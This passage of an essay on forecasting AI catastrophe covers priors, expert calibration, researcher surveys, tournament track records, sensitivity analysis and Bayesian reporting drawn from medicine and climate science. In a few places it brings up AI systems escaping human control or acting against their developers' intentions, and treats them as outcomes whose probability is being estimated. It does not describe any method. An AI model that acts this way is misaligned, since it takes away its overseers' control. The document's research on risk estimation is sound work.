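Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for only one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to collapse agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments respond to it. Forecasters have tried to deduce how much computation AGI needs from estimates of what the human brain does, but Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. The estimates also leave out whether people would lose control of the AI.

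The objection is stronger for forecasts of catastrophe than of dates. Cotra's forecast depended on guesses about the brain, but it also contained growth rates that other people later measured and corrected. A theory can be useful in this way even if it is wrong, as long as parts of it can be checked against evidence. Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI have few parts that can be checked. Carlsmith's argument has the form of a deduction from six premises, and he multiplies their probabilities correctly, but he chose each probability by judgement.

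Another reader of the essay pointed out that forecasters can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to stop them, and then estimate how much a defence would help. But forecasters cannot cleanly separate the danger of AI from the response to it, because human activity creates the risk and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of improving them. Two people with the same view of the technology could therefore report different probabilities because they assumed different amounts of safety work.

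Any forecaster who uses a model must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this allowance often dominates estimates of unlikely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who follows his advice will end up guessing, because no model can give the probability that it is wrong. They are right that the final number then includes a guess, but a forecaster can still show the model's result separately. Lifland published his model's dates next to his own, so readers could see that he had moved one of them by about a year and a half.

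### Testing the experts

A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still ask people to trust it because of a good track record. The most developed way of using such records is mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and scientists have used for questions on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. It weights each expert by their performance on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not.

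For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th percentile and the median 45% of the time, and so on. The table shows two invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

| Where the true value falls | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
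| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Calibration score** | | 0.62 | 0.0001 |

To get the score, let s be the share of true values in each row and p the expected share. The organisers calculate

2 × number of questions × sum of s ln(s/p)

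and look up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by bad luck. For A this would happen 62% of the time, and for B about once in 7,000 attempts. B is badly overconfident, because half of the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

Weighting experts by calibration alone would favor those who always give very wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Information scores usually differ much less than calibration scores, so in this example A would get thousands of times B's weight, or all the weight if B falls below the cutoff.

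Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for forecasts of AI. An organiser could ask about benchmark scores or company revenues to see which experts give ranges that are too narrow. Poor results for B would be a good reason to distrust B's narrow range for the arrival of AGI, but good results for A would be a much weaker reason to trust A's, since A may simply know more about benchmarks. The method may even base the whole forecast on one person's answers because of knowledge that is irrelevant to it. Its three percentiles also suit a date or a sum of money better than a yes-or-no event such as extinction.

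Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

They add that even a long record is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. The other is clearly better. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show this with squared-error scores, and around a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

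Those figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Testing them only on rare events helps far more. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and another gives each of them one in a million. If the first is right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Small probabilities are therefore testable, but testing forecasts of extinction by AI this way would take hundreds of rare events similar enough to it for the skill to carry over, and nobody has a list of such events.

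### Asking thousands of researchers

Some forecasters avoid choosing between experts by asking as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore the results. They suspect that people who go into AI research already believe it can change the world, and combining forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the 69-year gap to the time it takes to put a technology to use, but employers would be unlikely to wait that long to adopt machines that were cheaper and better than human workers. Sarma and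 colleagues also report that how a question is framed can move the answers by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had the same problem. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the two dates were now 2042 and 2098, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. A forecaster who wants a prior from experts can cite the survey for whichever date suits the argument.

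Both surveys asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A year later, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth, probably in part because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. In the later survey, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred researchers had moved their answers below that figure.

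Critics have also questioned who answers these surveys. One charge is that less worried people gave up partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that 95% of those who started in 2023 reached the end, and that the median would still be 5% even if all the dropouts were the least worried. This is a good answer about dropouts, but it doesn't cover people who never started. In the later survey, only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited responded. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names.

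The choice of group can change the answer greatly. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience the question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly.

The format of the question may matter even more. titotal describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates, answering in percentages, gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples and the format changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. Researchers who think about AI all day might also be harder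 to sway. But a median that moves that far can't reflect a belief people had settled on before they were asked.

### Scores on questions about AI

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also answered questions whose answers are now known. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked four questions about AI progress in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of only about 10% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

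The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, made the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His own forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress somewhat more than experts did. However, the panel was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

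Todd thinks many of his own forecasts were too low because he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. If other forecasters had the same doubt, one wrong guess explains several of these misses, and they should not be counted as separate errors. The survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 also appears to have underestimated progress. Its median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd counts the solution OpenAI claimed in September 2026 as an apparent success, though mathematicians have not finished checking it.

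The Forecasting Research Institute also reported one of the panel's results as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario matched reality best. The institute corrected this after criticism in which titotal played an important part, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ a lot. For example, someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think there is no chance that a majority will.

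Superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress, and they also give lower estimates of extinction than AI experts do. Answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggest that correcting the first error would justify only a limited increase in their extinction estimates. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. On these figures, someone who went from certain of slow progress to certain of rapid progress should multiply their estimate by five. The sceptics and the concerned group in the institute's 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 150, although they were estimating a more extreme outcome. Most of that gap would remain even if everyone agreed about the speed of progress.

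Since nobody can score forecasts of extinction, the tournament rewarded people partly for predicting other participants' forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. Their success shows that they understood the group, but it is evidence about the risk only if the group was roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people in future tournaments could do well by copying the medians already published. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so it will take decades to learn directly whether short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts.

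### Starting with smaller losses

The AI forecasts that Harford described offer another way to build a record. The project's correct name is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, and the Forecasting Research Institute launched it in September 2026. Four leading AI models forecast each outcome, and the institute publishes the median (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models do their own web research, and the forecasts are updated weekly (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). At launch, the median forecast was a 6% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2050. Harford's figure was lower, perhaps because the forecasts had changed by the time he wrote.

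For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2% on a similar question. The institute thinks the models deserve some trust because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on the institute's forecasting test, which again used questions whose answers people could check.

The models may not be independent of the experts either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts risk question. The 10% in its title matches the experts' latest median. The paper warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and developers' choices in shaping the models' behaviour. The models in the Risk Outlook can also look up such polls online. Someone who has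 already counted the surveys should therefore give little extra weight to a language model that agrees with them.

The smaller losses in the Risk Outlook come from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. The Risk Outlook sets several levels of severity for these losses, and each can be reached through deaths, illness or equivalent economic damage (for example, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion). A run of expensive cyberattacks could therefore confirm many of the forecasts without providing any evidence about how likely AI is to kill people.

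Forecasts of smaller losses can also come true without giving much evidence for either side. In the institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio of the superforecasters' figure to the experts' is only 1.13, so the event would do little to show which group forecast better, though in 2022 the two disagreed strongly about extinction. It would be stronger evidence against the public's forecast.

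Extrapolating from a record of small losses to extinction raises the same problem as the terrorism data. titotal expects that a curve fitted to deaths from AI so far would give a very low chance of extinction, but the curve would describe AI systems people have already used, while those who worry about extinction are concerned with systems nobody has built yet.

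## Showing how much the answer depends on the prior

Forecasters cannot yet settle on a prior for AI catastrophe through argument or track records, but they can show readers how much their forecast would change with a different prior. Statisticians developed most of the techniques for this in medicine and economics, where there is more data and less disagreement about what it means.

### Changing one input at a time

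The simplest sensitivity analysis re-runs a forecast with only one input changed. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* did this for the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 model of when transformative AI will arrive. The model assumes that AI will transform society once it can write scientific text that a human judge cannot tell from a scientist's. To estimate how much computation that would take, it uses a scaling law, an equation, fitted to the results of earlier language models, that relates a model's errors to its size and training data. It then projects when somebody could afford that much computation.

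Two of the inputs are mostly guesswork. One is how much text the AI must produce before a judge can spot it. The other is the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect reasoner. Epoch AI polled its staff about both, and thought the slowdown factor was perhaps the most subjective input in the model. The table's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

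| Change to the Direct Approach | Median arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None (slowdown factor between 6.6 and 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| AI must pass as human over ten times as much text | 2057 |

Readers can quickly see from a table like this which inputs are worth arguing about. But the size of each effect depends on how much someone chose to change the input. The slowdown factor moves the median by six years in one row and 43 in another. Changes that moved the median earlier had much smaller effects, and the earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. By default, the model takes into account that the largest training runs so far have not produced transformative AI, so its median had little room to move earlier.

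Changing inputs one at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose AI could reach some capability by either of two research routes, one of which would succeed in 2032 and the other in 2033. Delaying the faster route by ten years moves the forecast by only one year, and delaying the slower route by ten years doesn't move it at all. A forecaster who ran both tests would call the date robust. But a chip shortage might well delay both routes by ten years, which would move the date to 2042.

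The same problem occurs in a milder form when inputs multiply each other. If a forecast requires ten doublings of six months each, raising either number by half adds 30 months to the wait, but raising both adds 75. Changes can also partly offset each other. In Kokotajlo's tests of the AI Futures Model, a faster recent doubling time removed most of the five-year delay caused by dropping the accelerating curve.

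Trying every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with three values each require 59,049 runs. Modellers usually have a program draw all the inputs at random thousands of times instead. This captures joint effects if the program also accounts for which inputs tend to be high or low together, but readers can't tell from the single spread of dates how each input affected the result. Running a few complete sets of inputs, each of which a real person might believe, is often more informative.

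### A sceptic's prior and an enthusiast's

Doctors often disagree about a new treatment before anyone has tested it properly. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, proposed that the analysis of a trial should show how the results should change the opinions of both sides. Their sceptic has a bell-shaped prior centred on no benefit, with a 5% chance that the treatment works as well as its backers hope. Their enthusiast's prior is centred on the hoped-for benefit, with a 5% chance of no benefit. A neutral prior is spread so widely that the data almost entirely determine the conclusion. Good results are convincing if they would persuade the sceptic, and bad results are convincing if they would persuade the enthusiast.

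Their first example was a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. Before anyone had disclosed the results, ten specialists said what they expected and how large a benefit they would require before recommending neutrons routinely. On average, they required one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5%. Together they gave a 26% chance to a benefit that large and a 28% chance to neutrons being worse than ordinary radiotherapy. Earlier trials, which had used different doses, pointed strongly against neutrons. When a committee reviewed the new trial after 59 deaths, patients on neutrons were dying about 1.5 times as fast as those on ordinary radiotherapy, though with so few deaths this could have been chance.

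Spiegelhalter and colleagues worked with the logarithm of the ratio of death rates, so that positive numbers favour neutrons. They expressed each prior as if it came from an imaginary earlier trial with n₀ deaths. The new central estimate is then an average weighted by deaths:

posterior mean = (n₀ × prior mean + m × trial estimate) / (n₀ + m)

The specialists' prior had a mean of 0.169 and carried the same weight as data from 48 deaths. The real trial had m = 59 deaths and an estimate of −0.416. The average of the two, weighted by deaths, is −0.154, which corresponds to a death rate about 17% higher for neutron patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculated the top three rows of the table, and applying their 5% rules to the same data gives the other two.

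| Prior | Chance of a worthwhile benefit before the trial | Same, after 59 deaths | Chance that neutrons are worse, after 59 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' opinion | 26% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Earlier trials | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| Neutral | None stated | 0.2% | 94% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.1% | 85% |
| Enthusiast | 50% | 3% | 40% |

The enthusiast still thinks neutrons are probably slightly better than ordinary radiotherapy, but sees only a 3% chance of a benefit large enough to matter. People with any of these priors could therefore back the lead investigator's decision to stop enrolling patients, as the committee did, without agreeing on which prior was right.

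The method is harder to apply to AI catastrophe because there is no standard for how sceptical the sceptic's prior should be. In a clinical trial, the sceptic's and the enthusiast's priors both depend on the benefit that doctors hope for. For human extinction, an author could give the sceptic a prior of 0.12%, the median among sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, or 1 in 30 million, the median answer in one of the institute's surveys of the public. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the first probability to about 11% and the second to 1 in 300,000, so an author who wants a forecast to look robust can pick the milder sceptic.

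Medical statisticians have partly dealt with this by asking authors to defend every prior they use. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of methods for assessing health technology, asks authors to use a range of priors and state the evidence behind each one. It warns that people's own priors tend to be biased in predictable ways, and suggests standard priors, such as the sceptic's, as a guide to a reasonable range. Spiegelhalter, in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*, calls such a set a "community" of priors, because the people with a stake in an evaluation hold many different views.

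In a clinical trial, the sceptic and the enthusiast also agree about how probable the results are under each possible effect of the treatment, but people who disagree about AI often don't agree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Newport and Hubinger drew very different conclusions from the same hacking attacks, and they might still have disagreed if they had started with the same prior. A sceptical version of an AI forecast therefore needs the sceptic's reading of the evidence as well as the sceptic's prior.

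### Leaving the prior to the reader

Another option is to publish only the strength of the evidence. Hildreth (1963), in *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients*, listed what a statistician might send after analysing an observation for a client who holds the prior and makes the decision, when the two have difficulty exchanging information. If the client is choosing between two precise hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is all they need from the data, and they can multiply their prior odds by it to get their posterior odds.

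Suppose a forecaster judges that a new finding is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe by some date as it is if AI won't. Readers with different priors can all use that number.

| Reader's prior | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 111 |
| 1% | 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 36% | Already there |
| 30% | 68% | Already there |

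The calculation also works backwards. Suppose a reader would support a costly precaution if the probability of catastrophe were at least 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing by 5 gives prior odds of 1 to 45, or about 2.2%. This reader only needs to judge whether their prior was above or below 2.2%. An author could print this break-even prior for several thresholds. With the same evidence, it is 0.2% for someone who would act at 1%, and 17% for someone who would act only at 50%.

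The likelihood ratio can still depend on a prior, because "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many different events. Suppose that, compared with no catastrophe, the finding is nine times as probable if AI will escape human control and equally probable if people will misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks the two kinds of catastrophe are equally likely averages 9 and 1 to get a ratio of 5. One who expects loss of control to account for only a tenth of the risk gets 1.8, and one who expects it to account for nine tenths gets 8.2. Forecasters should therefore publish a separate ratio for each kind and let readers choose the weights.

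Readers can count the finding twice by multiplying the ratio by a probability that already reflects it. This is easy to do when the finding has been in the news for weeks. The author can help by giving a date and asking readers what they believed before then.

### Informing readers or advising them

Some readers want to know what to do, and a likelihood ratio doesn't tell them. Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, studied when the report that gives the best advice differs from the one that gives the best information. They compare two measures of how badly a reader expects to do:

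decision risk = E[L(c(X), θ)]

communication risk = E[min over d of E[L(d, θ) | c(X)]]

X is the data, c(X) is the report, θ is the truth and d is the reader's decision. L is the loss from a decision given the truth, and E is an average using the reader's own prior. Decision risk is the loss a reader expects if they must follow the report's recommendation. Communication risk is the loss they expect if they combine the report with their own prior and then choose for themselves. If everyone has the same prior and the same aims, the analyst can minimize both risks by reporting the best decision. The two goals can conflict when readers differ.

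One of Andrews and Shapiro's examples concerns deworming drugs. In an early trial, 15 treated children gained an average of 0.9 kg and 14 untreated children gained 1.0 kg, so the estimated effect was −0.1 kg, although researchers saw no reason why the drugs would make children gain less. If the drugs cannot reduce weight gain, zero must be closer to the truth than −0.1 kg, so zero is the better report for a government that has to act on the number it is given. But −0.1 kg is more useful to readers who draw their own conclusions, because a more negative result is stronger evidence against a large benefit. They can round it up to zero themselves, but they couldn't recover it if the study reported only zero. Andrews and Shapiro found that none of the four deworming studies with negative estimates had rounded them up to zero.

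In another example, a trial finds that several drugs look equally promising. If doctors have to follow the report, it should recommend one drug at random, because treating nobody is worse. If doctors can choose for themselves, it should call the trial inconclusive, so that a doctor who already prefers one of the drugs knows the trial gives no reason to switch. One report dominates another if it is at least as good for every reader and better for some. Every possible report here is dominated in at least one of the two cases. Recommending a single drug leaves out the fact that the drugs looked equally promising, which readers with other priors could have used.

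Andrews and Shapiro showed that averaging the risk over all readers does not generally remove this conflict. Under some technical conditions, the conflict does disappear when the analyst cares only about the reader who expects to do worst and the audience includes every mixture of its members' priors. The best recommendation for that reader is then also the best way to inform them, because they would make the same choice even after seeing all the data.

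Publishing all the data would satisfy readers who think for themselves, but readers have limited time, and much of the evidence in AI forecasting was never in a data set. Andrews and Shapiro ask in their slides on *A Model of Scientific Communication* why anyone would write papers if publishing the data were enough. A forecaster with room for two numbers can publish one for planning and one for judging the model. The Direct Approach gives 2025 as its 10th percentile for the arrival of transformative AI, and that year has passed without it. Planning requires a forecast with the past dates removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, but judging the model requires the original figure, which shows how much probability it put on an early arrival that did not happen.

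### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some economists prefer to report every answer that a family of assumptions allows. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer re-analysed data on whether executions deter murder. He imagined several researchers who disagreed about which other causes of murder the analysis had to include, and gave the highest and lowest estimate each could reach. Only for the researcher he called the right winger did every estimate in the range show deterrence. The others could find that executions reduced murders or increased them, and Leamer concluded that the data could not settle whether executions deter murder.

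Charles Manski, another economist, starts by assuming as little as possible about missing data, then adds assumptions to see how much each one narrows the answer. His method can be applied to AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, to which about 10% of the invited researchers responded. Of those who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Someone who assumes nothing about the other 90% can conclude only that between 5% and 95% of the invited researchers hold that view. Assuming that the share among nonrespondents is within 20 percentage points of the share among respondents narrows the range to between 33% and 69%. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but make the conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

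In online debates about AI timelines, some critics want forecasters to treat their own beliefs in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster is choosing the median for some input and has no good reason to prefer 40 or 50. The critics would run the model on every value from 40 to 50 and publish the resulting range of probabilities. A forecaster who does this can still reject some values. They might have good reason to think that 2060 is too late for the median date of AGI, but no reason to choose 2034 over 2037.

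A range of probabilities is different from a wide spread of dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to spread their probability over many years. Someone following this advice might give AGI a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2070, but would still have an exact probability for each year. An imprecise forecaster might put the chance by 2035 between 30% and 60% and decline to choose a number in that range.

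An imprecise forecast may not be enough to decide what to do. An official who should act if the probability is at least 10% can use a range of 15% to 40%, or one of 1% to 5%, but a range of 2% to 35% leaves the decision open. A single figure of 12% would resolve it, but if the forecaster could just as well have published 8%, the official would be acting on an arbitrary choice without knowing it. Publishing a best guess with the range gives the official a number to act on and shows how weakly it is supported.

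Evidence doesn't always narrow a range of estimates. In the table of likelihood ratios, priors between 0.1% and 30% became posteriors between 0.5% and 68%, so the gap more than doubled even though everyone agreed about the evidence. If the range includes 0% and 100%, no evidence can narrow it, so someone has to rule out the extreme priors, which is also a judgement.

### How a neutral prior misled climate scientists

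Climate scientists had a long argument about priors over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Many studies used a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every value up to some high limit, such as 10 or 20°C. This looks like a way of having no opinion, but a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Sensitivity can be written as

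S = F/λ

F is the extra heat that the doubling traps, about 4 watts per square metre. λ is how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree it warms. The table shows each range's prior probability relative to the middle row, under a uniform prior on S and under a uniform prior on λ.

| Sensitivity S | Matching values of λ | Relative weight, uniform in S | Relative weight, uniform in λ |
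|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4°C | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 to 8°C | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 to 16°C | 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The uniform prior on S makes 8 to 16°C four times as probable as 2 to 4°C, while the uniform prior on λ makes it a quarter as probable. Suppose that S is between 2 and 8°C, and that the evidence is ten times as probable for any value below 4°C as for any value above it. The probability that S is above 4°C is then 17% with the uniform prior on S and 5% with the uniform prior on λ.

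The choice of prior matters most for the upper tail. When λ is small, a slight change in it changes S a lot, so it is hard to distinguish 6°C from 10°C using climate measurements. In *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), James Annan and Julia Hargreaves noted that many studies gave more than a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 6°C. They argued that the uniform prior on S was indefensible, and that more reasonable priors put the 95% limit close to 4°C.

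*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Steven Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) reported results under both kinds of prior.

| Prior | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over feedbacks, their main choice | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Uniform over sensitivity | 2.8 to 4.5°C | 2.4 to 5.7°C |

The bottom of the 90% range differs by 0.1°C and the top by 1°C. The choice of prior therefore matters to readers planning for the worst case, but not to those who mainly want to know whether warming will be serious.

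AI forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone who knows only that time horizons double every two to twelve months might use a uniform prior over that range, which gives a 60% chance that a doubling takes more than six months. They could equally have used a uniform prior over the number of doublings a year, from one to six, which gives only a 20% chance. A forecast with a "neutral" prior should therefore name the scale on which the prior is neutral and give the result for at least one other scale.

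### Models that readers can run

An interactive model lets readers try their own inputs without waiting for the author to test them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a website for this, and Epoch AI used to offer a similar tool for the Direct Approach. Readers could change many of Epoch's inputs, including the slowdown factor, but the tool stalled on values far outside the original range.

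The scaling law was not among the adjustable inputs. Researchers at Epoch AI had found that the published scaling law did not fit the data it was derived from, so Convergence Analysis tried the corrected one in a separate notebook of Epoch's code. The correction moved the notebook's median from 2054 to 2044. With the original scaling law, the website's median had been 2033, 21 years earlier than the notebook's, so the gap between the two versions of the model was about twice as large as the effect of the correction. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions used different values for the slowdown factor and the required length of text.

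Default settings also change. The Direct Approach had a median of 2036 in an early re-run and 2033 when Convergence Analysis tested it, and its page now gives 2029. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of changes on the page, which shows that it revised its ranges for growth in spending and in the efficiency of training methods in October 2023. Epoch switched off the interactive version in March 2024 but left the code public. The technical appendix still centres growth in spending on 62.7% a year, with a spread that reproduces the range Epoch had replaced, so anyone who rebuilt the model from the appendix would get an outdated forecast.

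Adjusting a model's inputs cannot show readers what a different model would predict. The AI Futures Model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected smaller gains in research speed before that point. A reader who tried every setting of the older model might still not have arrived at the newer model's forecast.

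Running one group's model with another group's inputs can show whether the two groups disagree about more than the inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran Epoch's model with answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's questions covered only three of the inputs, so Hadshar kept Epoch's values for the rest.

| Input or result | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
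|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency, powers of ten a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Median arrival of transformative AI** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| **Chance by 2070, from the model** | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| **Chance by 2070, asked directly** | Not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

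Growth in spending explained the largest part of the difference between the medians, and growth in efficiency explained almost as much. The comparison is rough because Epoch's ranges were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time and the tournament's 90% of the time. The forecasters also answered before some of the research behind Epoch's numbers existed, and about a third of the experts on these questions came from fields other than AI or existential risk.

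The last two rows matter more. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced odds of transformative AI by 2070 about 29 times as high as the odds they stated directly. For the experts, the factor was about 10. So most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Epoch's forecast came from something other than the three inputs they supplied. They may have thought that transformative AI needs far more computation, or that computation alone would not be sufficient. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions. The survey asked about a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, while the model counts transformative AI as arriving once enough computation is available to train it. Hadshar warned against treating the model's output as the forecasters' beliefs.

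Without the direct question, readers might have taken 2065 for the superforecasters' median arrival date. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a less than 4% chance of arrival even by 2070. Anyone who publishes a model with other people's inputs should also ask those people to estimate the result directly.

### Guidelines for the write-up

Surveys had found that published statistical analyses often leave out important information. In response, Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, combined earlier checklists, such as the ten-point one in *Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (2017), with more detailed requirements and a long worked example. He asks authors to explain the model and its priors, report how they did the computation, describe the posterior, state the criteria for any decision, test how sensitive the results are to the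 priors, and provide what others need to reproduce the analysis.

Explaining a prior includes justifying it and checking what it predicts before any data are added. Laplace's rule fails this check for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research. The sensitivity test should cover the author's decisions as well as the estimates, since a prior can change an estimate a lot without changing what anyone should do, as in the neutron trial. If the author uses the evidence to choose between hypotheses, Kruschke also asks for the posterior probability that would justify the choice and the lowest prior that would produce that posterior. The 2.2% figure is the lowest such prior for a reader who would act at 10%.

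Kruschke wrote the guidelines for analyses with a data set and a formal model, so the requirements about computation do not apply to an estimate like Hubinger's. He could meet the others in a few sentences by stating the probability he started from, which evidence moved him most and by what factor, and the lowest prior from which that evidence would still bring a reader to 10%.

A forecast built on code, such as *AI 2027*, also has to be reproducible. Because the code was public, titotal could find the mistake in its formula for research speedups. Testing a dozen priors would not have revealed that mistake.

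## Who should own the prior when a forecast informs policy

An official who acts on a forecast relies on one prior, or a narrow range of them, however many the forecaster tested. Owning that prior means choosing it, defending it against objections, and answering for the consequences of acting on it. One person rarely does all three. Suppose a government requires companies to get a licence before training very large AI models, and cites a forecast that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The forecaster chose the prior two years earlier for a blog post. A civil servant who has never met the forecaster has to defend it to a committee. The minister answers for the cost of the licences if the danger turns out not to be real, and for the damage if the rule was too weak. Unless they agreed on their roles beforehand, each can blame the others. The argument over whether Cotra's median was also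 Open Philanthropy's view was a small-scale example.

### Can forecasters leave values to somebody else?

An obvious way to divide the work is for the forecaster to supply the probabilities and the official to make the value judgements. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether this can work.

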